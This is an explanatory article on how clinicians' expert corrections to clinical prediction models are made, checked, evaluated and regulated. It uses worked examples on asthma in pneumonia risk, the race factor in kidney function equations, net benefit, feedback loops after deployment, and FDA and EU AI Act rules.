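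A true belief about causes can make predictions worse when a model only needs to capture associations. Doctors know that statins prevent heart attacks, but they prescribe them to people at high risk. Suppose that 51 of 400 patients who take a statin have a heart attack (12.8%), as do 60 of 600 who don't (10%). A model used only to find high-risk patients should give statin users the higher prediction. If a doctor forbids this and statin use is the only input, the model predicts the pooled rate of 11.1% for both groups. The doctor's belief is about the drug's effect on a given patient, not the difference in risk between patients who take it and patients who don't. In the asthma case, the admission decision did depend on cause, so the doctors were right to object.

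Experts also make mistakes when entering what they know. For example, risk falls as kidney function improves but rises with creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. A doctor thinking of kidney function may enter by mistake that risk falls as creatinine rises.

Finally, experts disagree with one another. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used the judgements of 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow, who had each graded the same 60 cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable) using six variables. Their agreement was 0.38 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

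### Race in the kidney function equation

Some accepted knowledge, such as the race adjustment in kidney function estimates, does not fit neatly into one of these categories. Doctors usually estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood, from a patient's creatinine, age and sex rather than measuring it directly. Two standard American equations, both fitted by regression, also multiplied the estimate for Black patients by a factor that HCPLive (2026) gives as 1.159 in the CKD-EPI equation and 1.210 in the older MDRD equation. The factor had a basis in data, because Black people have higher creatinine on average and multiplying brought their estimates closer to their measured GFR.

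The race multiplier also delayed Black patients' access to transplants. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney once their estimated GFR is 20 or lower. For a Black patient, an estimate of 18 became 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so the patient's kidneys had to deteriorate further before waiting time began.

In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a task force to reconsider the factor. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how the task force compared 26 approaches over ten months and heard testimony from patients and clinicians. It recommended a 2021 version of CKD-EPI, which researchers had refitted without race.

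Refitting the equation has a different effect from deleting the factor. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that deletion alone would raise the share of Black adults classed as having kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 981,038 people. The 2021 equation also changes the terms for age, sex and creatinine, so its errors affect both Black people and others. According to *CYSTATIN C*, it tends to underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports that the equation lowers the estimated number of Americans with kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million.

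The clearest benefit to patients came from correcting the transplant waiting list. Transplant programmes had to find Black candidates whose waiting time would have begun earlier without the race factor, and backdate it. Slides from SRTR, the US registry of transplant recipients, date this policy to January 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates were credited with a median of 1.7 more years of waiting time. Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change, then levelled off. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

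Many patients could not regain the time they had lost. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a centre where 274 Black patients were eligible for a correction, but only 109 received one. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died.

Other effects depend on the population. In one cohort, *When equations disagree* found that up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the 2021 equation, which could delay their diagnosis. Among 21,617 people in Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found a modest rise in kidney disease among those of African ancestry and almost no change in classification overall. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found little effect on the dosing of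 diabetes drugs in 300 Black patients.

Critics of the race factor argue that race is a social category, that hospitals record it inconsistently, and that a single multiplier makes no sense for a patient with one Black and one white parent. But *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that the same estimate from the 2021 equation corresponds to different measured GFRs in Black and non-Black people, and that laboratories adopted the equation before any proper debate. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites one study in which the refitted equation had only modest bias, and another in which removing race from creatinine equations made them clearly less accurate.

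The factor described a real average difference, and a check against the original data would have supported it, so it was not simply false. The dispute was over whether race should be used as a proxy for the unknown causes of that difference, and who should bear the error if the factor was removed.

### What people do when they correct a model

In the kidney case, experts argued for years over one number. In steering, one person often has to make dozens of quick corrections, and experiments show how this task affects both the person and the corrections.

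*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 153 crowd workers reviewed 90 images. A supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces, with errors in 18 of the images. One group corrected the boxes, believing that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong. The researchers had actually prepared all the results in advance.

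People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate (p < 0.01 for both). This happened whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember an error better after fixing it.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) gives this finding only limited support. The two groups in the first study differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the system, so the new study added the missing combinations of task and belief. It analysed 107 people, some of them from the first study. Those who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse, but their trust and their estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly from the others'. The abstract nevertheless states that both fell.

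In two further experiments, 144 crowd workers and 94 students reviewed a program that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some also corrected the list of words it relied on. Giving feedback had no detectable effect on trust. Participants in every group, including those who gave no feedback, came to think the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. An expert's impression that a model has improved is therefore poor evidence that steering worked.

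*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately people correct a model. In two experiments, 713 people had six seconds per image to confirm or move a box around a blurred face. On average, their final boxes covered 76% of the face in the first experiment and 78% in the second. In the first, coverage was 88% on easy images and 62% on hard ones. It was also lower when the model's box was wrong and needed correcting (69%) than when it was right (80%). Part of that gap arises because anyone who accepts a correct box scores 100%. The order in which people saw the model's errors made little difference.

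None of these participants was correcting a clinical model, and a doctor given more than six seconds should make fewer slips. The harm from a slip also depends on the steering method. Marks in an irrelevant place did a lot of damage with the penalty based on influence functions, but with the input-gradient penalty in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, they changed accuracy on images of clothing by only 1.4 percentage points.

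### Pooling experts who disagree

A hospital can combine several experts' answers, but a simple vote may work badly. Sylolypavan and colleagues fitted a random forest to each consultant's 60 grades and applied the 11 models to 2,600 cases from HiRID, another intensive care database. Half of these patients left intensive care alive within the hour, and half died. Agreement between pairs of models averaged only 0.255, and was lower for patients who left alive (0.21) than for those who died (0.28).

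A model fitted to the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 of 0.254. The researchers then kept only the consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well, which they took as a sign of consistent judgement. The majority vote of this smaller group gave an F1 of 0.438.

Consistency is a weak reason to trust a consultant, however, because the grades of someone who always applies the same wrong rule are also easy to reproduce. The scoring also counted only A as correct for patients who survived and only E for those who died, which penalises consultants who avoid extreme grades. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and less extreme cut-offs, the selected group had only a slight advantage, and models of the more consistent consultants tended to do worse (correlation −0.51).

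A more careful procedure has five steps:

1. Each expert answers alone, so that nobody defers to a senior colleague.
2. The questions include some repeats, which expose slips, and some with known answers, which expose false beliefs.
3. Experts who do well on the known answers get more weight.
4. Software combines the answers in a way that preserves disagreement.
5. The experts discuss the questions on which they differ most, since they may have understood them differently.

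The fourth step matters because averaging can create false certainty. Suppose one doctor's prior for a log odds ratio has mean 0.7 and another's has mean −0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. Treating them as independent measurements gives a combined prior with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.14, which neither doctor believes and which is narrower than either doctor's prior. An equal mixture of the two priors has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.49, so the data have more influence on the result.

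### Testing a belief against the data

Statisticians can also test whether a prior conflicts with the data. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the data give an estimate b with standard error e, they calculate

z = (b − m) / √(s² + e²)

If the prior and the data describe the same quantity, z should rarely fall outside −2 to 2. A value outside that range is a reason to investigate before combining the prior with the data. But a vague prior almost never fails this test, because a large s makes z small.

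Software can also learn how reliable the expert is. *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (2016) models the expert's feedback as data, and this model can include the quality of the expert's knowledge. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) develops algorithms for a teacher who sometimes names the wrong feature, whereas earlier work had assumed that the teacher never errs.

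A simple version gives the doctor's prior an 80% chance of being sound and assigns the other 20% to a vague alternative with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The data then update these chances according to how well each prior predicted the estimate. The table applies this to the doctor in the earlier example, who believed that asthma raises the log odds of death by 0.7, give or take 0.2. The study's estimate is 0.1.

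| Standard error of the study | z | Two-sided p | Trust in the doctor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (small study) | −1.3 | 0.18 | 80% |
| 0.05 (large study) | −2.9 | 0.004 | 22% |

This protects a model from an expert's false belief or accidental error. But if the study used records of asthmatic patients who had received prompt intensive care, the software would learn to give less weight to a doctor's correct judgment.

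Expert feedback can also lead a model to count the same data twice. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) point out in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* that people who see a model's estimates tend to repeat them. Suppose a model shows an 80% probability that a variable matters, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the doctor leaves that estimate unchanged. Software that treats this answer as independent evidence multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. Daee and colleagues instead divide the odds in the doctor's answer by the odds displayed, and multiply the model's odds by the result. Here the result is 1, so the probability stays at 80%.

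They tested this on a linear model that predicted product ratings from the words in reviews. In the group that saw the model's estimates, 22 people judged the relevance of up to 70 keywords. Their feedback lowered the average squared error from 1.835 to 1.744, and the correction lowered it further to 1.705, improving the result for every participant. The method assumes that people rationally combine their own knowledge with the estimates they see, so it would undervalue feedback from a doctor who ignored the estimates and reached the same answer independently. The code is public.

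### Showing the expert the evidence

Software cannot tell a slip from a considered objection, but the expert often can. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) describes people's feedback on explanations as imprecise and variable, and suggests asking them to confirm earlier feedback. For a proposed change to a clinical model, this could work as follows:

1. The expert states the belief and the reason for it before seeing the model's estimate, which avoids the repetition that Daee and colleagues found.
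2. Software refits the model with the change and lists the patients whose predictions move most.
3. It shows records that contradict the belief, together with the treatment those patients received.
4. The expert withdraws the change, limits it to certain patients, or explains why the records mislead.
5. Developers store the decision and its reason.

The survey by Teso and colleagues includes a related method, CINCER, which pairs a suspicious label with a training case that contradicts it, so that a person can correct whichever is wrong. The survey also lists the principle that a system should always honour feedback, because people who see their feedback disregarded may stop giving it. Automatic weighting conflicts with this principle, so software that reduces an expert's influence should tell the expert that it has done so and why.

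Seeing the evidence would probably stop the doctor who confused creatinine with kidney function. But it might also persuade a doctor to drop a correct objection to the asthma pattern, because thousands of records would appear to contradict the objection.

### What outside evidence can decide

When an expert disagrees with records of past care, the disagreement does not show which is right, because the records can be biased in just the way the expert describes. Agreement does not show that the expert is right either, since the expert may have learned a mistaken belief from the same kind of patients. Checking the expert's claim requires evidence that does not share the suspected bias.

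A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence about a treatment because patients are assigned to it by chance. The heart-rhythm trial overturned a belief that most experts held. But researchers can't assign a characteristic such as asthma, and withholding prompt care from asthmatic patients would be unethical.

Records from other hospitals can help test whether early intensive care explains the asthma pattern, if those hospitals treat patients differently. If it does, the pattern should weaken or reverse where asthmatic patients wait as long as everyone else. Finding the same pattern at hospitals that also treat asthmatic patients promptly would prove little.

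Causal analysis tries to make a fair comparison within existing records. In the statin example, suppose the hospital also knows who had high cholesterol before treatment:

| Cholesterol before treatment | Heart attacks with statin | Heart attacks without statin |
|---|---|---|
| High (400 patients) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Not high (600 patients) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| All patients | 51 of 400 (12.8%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

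Within each row of similar patients, statin users have a quarter fewer heart attacks. Weighting the two rows by their share of all patients gives an estimated risk of 9.6% if everyone took a statin and 12.8% if nobody did. These estimates are consistent with the doctor's belief. The adjustment works only if cholesterol accounts for all the relevant differences between users and non-users, which can't be proved from the records. It also needs both treated and untreated patients in every row, and the asthma records may not include both.

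Sometimes a better measurement can settle part of a dispute. Measured GFR shows how far each kidney equation errs in each group. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that race was not associated with the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood, so using it may remove the need for the race factor. However, the cystatin C test is relatively expensive and not widely available. Where doctors have only creatinine, measured GFR can show how large the remaining errors are, but it can't determine how those errors should be divided between groups.

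If a hospital has to decide before such evidence exists, it can compare how harmful the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose that wrongly sending an asthmatic patient home is 20 times as bad as admitting one needlessly. Admission is then the better choice if the doctor has more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being right. Even the 22% trust that remained after the large study would favor admission.

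## What a steered model needs before clinical use

Suppose a hospital accepts the doctors' objection and has developers correct its pneumonia model so that asthma raises the predicted risk of death. Emergency doctors will use the predictions to decide whom to admit. Before they do, the developers need to show that the predictions are accurate for new patients, that acting on them would do more good than harm, and that patients fare better when doctors have the model. The correction complicates all three tests because the model now contradicts the records by design.

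### Other hospitals and later years

The developers first freeze the model so that nobody changes it during testing, then apply it to patients from other hospitals and from years after the training data ended. HACHI's brain injury model had a much lower AUC at one of its two sites, while its kidney injury model maintained its performance in a later period. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". Each test covers only certain patients at a certain time.

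The developers should also test the uncorrected model on the same patients. This comparison is most informative at hospitals that treat asthmatic patients no faster than anyone else. If the uncorrected model scores better even there, the correction may be wrong.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should die. Developers usually plot observed risk against predicted risk, and the points for a well-calibrated model lie along the diagonal. They can also fit the line

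log odds of death = a + b × predicted log odds

where a should be 0 and b should be 1. A slope b below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, as they often are in an overfitted model.

AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a model predicts twice the true odds of death for every patient, the ranking is unaffected, but a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of 18%.

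Some of a steered model's miscalibration is intended, as with an edited curve. If the corrected model gives 100 asthmatic patients an average risk of 15% and only 5 die, the gap is expected at a hospital that treats asthma promptly. A gap among patients without asthma would need a different explanation, so the developers should check the two groups separately. They should also write down the gap they expect before they see the results, because otherwise they could blame any error on the correction.

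Checks on small subgroups are imprecise. With 5 deaths among 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 2% to 11%. If none of 20 women over 80 with asthma died, their true risk could still be as high as 17%.

### Net benefit at the decision threshold

Neither AUC nor calibration shows whether doctors should use a model. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. One had the higher AUC (0.67 compared with 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so it was better than the other model on one measure and worse on the other.

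Net benefit combines them by counting the decisions that a model would lead to. It requires a threshold, the lowest predicted risk at which a doctor would act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold from the gain P from treating a patient who needs it and the loss L from treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile if pP is greater than (1 − p)L, which gives a threshold of

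pₜ = L / (L + P)

If admitting a patient who would otherwise die is worth 19 times the harm of a needless admission, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The formula for net benefit, as in *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

TP is the number of patients above the threshold who have the outcome, FP is the number above it who do not, and n is the total number of patients. At a threshold of 5%, each false positive counts 1/19 as much as a true positive.

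In an example group of 1,000 patients, 104 died. Doctors following the original model would admit 500 patients, including 95 of the 104 who died. The model's net benefit is 0.095 − 0.405/19 = 0.074, equivalent to finding 74 deaths per 1,000 patients with no needless admissions. Doctors following the corrected model would admit the same 500 patients and another 60, all with asthma, 2 of whom died.

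| Policy | Patients admitted | Deaths among them in the records | Net benefit from the records | Deaths among them if the 60 had gone home | Net benefit in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Admit everyone | 1,000 | 104 | 0.057 | 111 | 0.064 |
| Original model | 500 | 95 | 0.074 | 95 | 0.074 |
| Corrected model | 560 | 97 | 0.073 | 104 | 0.080 |

According to the records, the correction slightly lowers the net benefit, because only 2 of the 60 extra patients (3%) died. But those patients had received intensive care. If 9 of them would have died at home, the corrected model is clearly better. Net benefit, like accuracy, can therefore mislead when past treatment has changed the outcomes. The developers can report net benefit under several assumptions about the risk at home, and state the risk above which the correction improves it. Here that risk is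 5%, the same as the threshold, or 3 deaths among the 60.

Doctors and patients also disagree about thresholds. A decision curve shows a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend a model for clinical use if it has the highest net benefit across the range.

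### Silent running and a trial

The next step is a silent run, in which the model makes predictions for current patients but doctors don't see them. This tests the software as well as the model. A variable that is complete in old records may arrive hours too late on the ward, or not until discharge. A silent run also shows the added workload, which in the example is about one more admission a day if 20 pneumonia patients arrive daily. Clinicians can review the patients for whom the versions with and without the correction disagree, and may find that the correction affects people they did not have in mind. But the outcomes still reflect usual care, so a silent run cannot show what would happen to asthmatic patients at home.

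Only a prospective comparison shows whether using the model helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) recommends a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without access to the model and compares the average outcomes of the two groups' patients.

Such trials need many patients. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10.4% to 8.4% with 80% probability takes about 3,300 patients per group if researchers randomise patients individually. Randomising doctors instead takes more, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If each doctor treats 50 patients and 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between doctors, the number is multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about 2. Each group then needs about 6,600 patients, of whom only about 660 would have asthma.

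A trial comparing the corrected model with usual care tests the model as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of the correction. A trial comparing the corrected model with the original would, but doctors who believe the original endangers asthmatic patients could hardly agree to use it.

Several of the most thorough clinical studies of steering stop well before clinical use. HACHI, the children's ventilator model and the Münster readmission model were all tested on records of past patients. The 2021 kidney equation did reach routine use, but the evidence on transplants comes from a before-and-after comparison, not a trial.

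### When using the model changes the data

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the model affects the outcomes that developers will next use to evaluate it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse how this affects AUC. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that accurately predicts six-month survival, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped.

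The table gives illustrative numbers for this example and for a helpful pneumonia model. Each case has two groups of equal size, and the treatment changes in only one of them.

| | Radiotherapy model | Pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment before | Radiotherapy for everyone | Early intensive care for nobody |
| Treatment after | Only for slow-growing tumours | Only for high-risk patients |
| Group whose treatment changes | Survival falls from 40% to 20% | Deaths fall from 30% to 15% |
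| Other group | Survival stays at 60% | Deaths stay at 10% |
| AUC | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 | Falls from 0.66 to 0.56 |

Using the radiotherapy model halved survival in one group, but its AUC rose because the two groups' outcomes moved further apart. Using the pneumonia model brought its two groups' outcomes closer together, so its AUC fell. A hospital that monitored only AUC would keep the first model and withdraw the second.

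AUC can also fall because using the model harms patients. If doctors had previously given everyone early intensive care and the model led them to withhold it from low-risk patients, more of those patients would die. Their death rate would move closer to that of high-risk patients, lowering the AUC. Interpreting a change in AUC therefore requires knowing how doctors treated patients before they used the model.

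van Amsterdam and colleagues tabulate which combinations indicate harm, but their proofs assume that doctors had treated either everyone or nobody, and that the model adds a single yes-or-no variable. The pneumonia records break the first assumption, since asthmatic patients already received different care. The researchers recommend the table only for judging past deployments that lacked a proper evaluation.

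They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. In the pneumonia example, high-risk patients still get a prediction of 30%, but only 15% now die, so the model is miscalibrated because using it reduced deaths.

Retraining a model on records collected after it was put into use can undo its benefit. Suppose a model identifies a group with a 30% risk of death, and doctors lower that risk to 15% by giving the group intensive care. A model refitted to the new records learns that the group's risk is 15%. If the threshold for intensive care is 20%, doctors stop providing it and deaths return to 30%. The asthma error arose in the same way, except that doctors had lowered the death rate through their usual care, without a model's guidance. The same effect can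 make a correct edit look like a mistake. If the corrected model sends more asthmatic patients to intensive care, their death rate will stay low, and a reviewer who sees only predictions and outcomes may conclude that the model overestimates their risk.

A harmful policy can also hide the evidence against it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, including those who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival then worsens without ECMO, and nobody learns whether improvements in the technology would have saved them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also describes cases where the prediction does not alter the outcome. A patient who would have died anyway dies after doctors withdraw treatment, and the record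 looks the same as if the withdrawal had caused the death.

One partial remedy, from *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, or to learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. However, those patients may have been healthier than their records show, which would make them an unrepresentative sample. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, such as the risk of death if the patient goes home. Fitting such a model requires either large randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. With any of these methods, the hospital has to store which prediction each doctor saw and what treatment followed.

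### Keeping track of expert changes

A steered model may change many times. Each change creates a new version, and the hospital needs to know which version produced a given prediction. An entry in the record of changes could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.3, replacing 1.2 |
| Change | Asthma score raised from −0.2 to +0.4 |
| Proposed by | A lung specialist |
| Reason | Low death rate reflects prompt intensive care |
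| Expected effect | More admissions with asthma; overprediction in this group |
| Tests | Calibration in other patients; net benefit at 5% |
| Approved by | Someone who did not propose the change |
| Reversal | If admissions exceed capacity, or new evidence contradicts the reason |

Test results also become less reliable when the same data are used to judge repeated changes. Suppose a useless change has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If clinicians try 20 such changes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. They can try changes on a separate set of patients and leave the final test set unused until a version is ready for release. Even then, if four releases a year contain only useless changes, there is a 19% chance that at least one passes, so developers should use a stricter passing threshold or regularly add new patients to the test set.

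A radiologist who corrects a concept for one patient is using the model as intended and should not need approval. A stored correction, an edited curve or a new rule strength also affects later patients. A sensible policy would let any trained clinician correct a single prediction and propose lasting changes, but let only a small group release a new version of the model.

### US rules on planned changes

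In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has exempted changes that the FDA approved in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) gives the current recommendations. It also covers when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

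The December 2024 version of the FDA guidance covers changes made by hand as well as automatic ones, and changes at a single hospital as well as those for all users. It lists the loss function among the parts that a manufacturer might plan to modify, so a plan could in principle include retraining with an expert's penalty. But each change must be specific and testable, and the FDA advises including only a few.

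A plan that let doctors redraw any curve would probably fail this requirement, but one that let a hospital set the asthma score between 0 and 0.5 and then required fixed tests would have a better chance. The guidance contains no example like this, so it is uncertain how the FDA would treat it.

The manufacturer has to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. If a version misses the preset criteria because of a change made under the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will keep test data away from developers, how they will handle repeated use of the data, and whether they can return to an earlier version. Departing from an approved plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and therefore illegal to sell.

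van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's earlier principles for monitoring mostly predictive performance. The 2024 text also asks for tracking of adverse events, but this would not reliably reveal deaths among patients from whom a model led doctors to withhold treatment.

### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems (those who develop a system or put their name to it) must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. They must also complete a conformity assessment before sale and monitor the system afterwards. Deployers, such as hospitals, must follow the instructions for use and assign trained people to oversee the system.

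None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, which include triage of emergency patients
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, which include many medical devices

The pneumonia model could fall under either heading, depending on how the hospital uses it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that medical devices will remain subject to both the AI Act and existing device law, although the European Commission can remove duplicate requirements. Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the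 update.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The regulation's introduction describes the exemption as lasting while the design "remains unchanged", but the binding article refers to "significant changes". It is therefore unclear whether editing one curve would end the exemption, and a hospital that makes frequent edits runs a greater risk of losing it.

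A hospital can also take on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system, which broadly means changing it in a way that affects compliance and that the original assessment did not foresee. A provider that wants clinicians to steer its model should therefore describe the permitted changes in that assessment. Overriding a single prediction is different, because the Act's human oversight rules require that people be able to do so.

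### Reporting a steered model

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 main items for authors reporting regression or machine learning models. It is not a law or a measure of quality. Collins and colleagues ask authors to report how they chose the variables, every step in building the model, any later updates, and performance in important subgroups, with confidence intervals. For a steered model, the building steps should include each expert change, even those the team tried and dropped.

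Two other items are directly relevant to the asthma error. Authors should state which treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. They should also state whether users will have to interact with the model and what expertise those users need.

The checklist also has an item on the qualifications of people who judge outcomes or variables, when this requires subjective interpretation, but no matching item for people who change the model. Authors can easily report who these people were, how many took part, what they saw before deciding, and how often they disagreed. Publishing the unsteered model's results next to the steered model's would let readers see what the experts' changes did.
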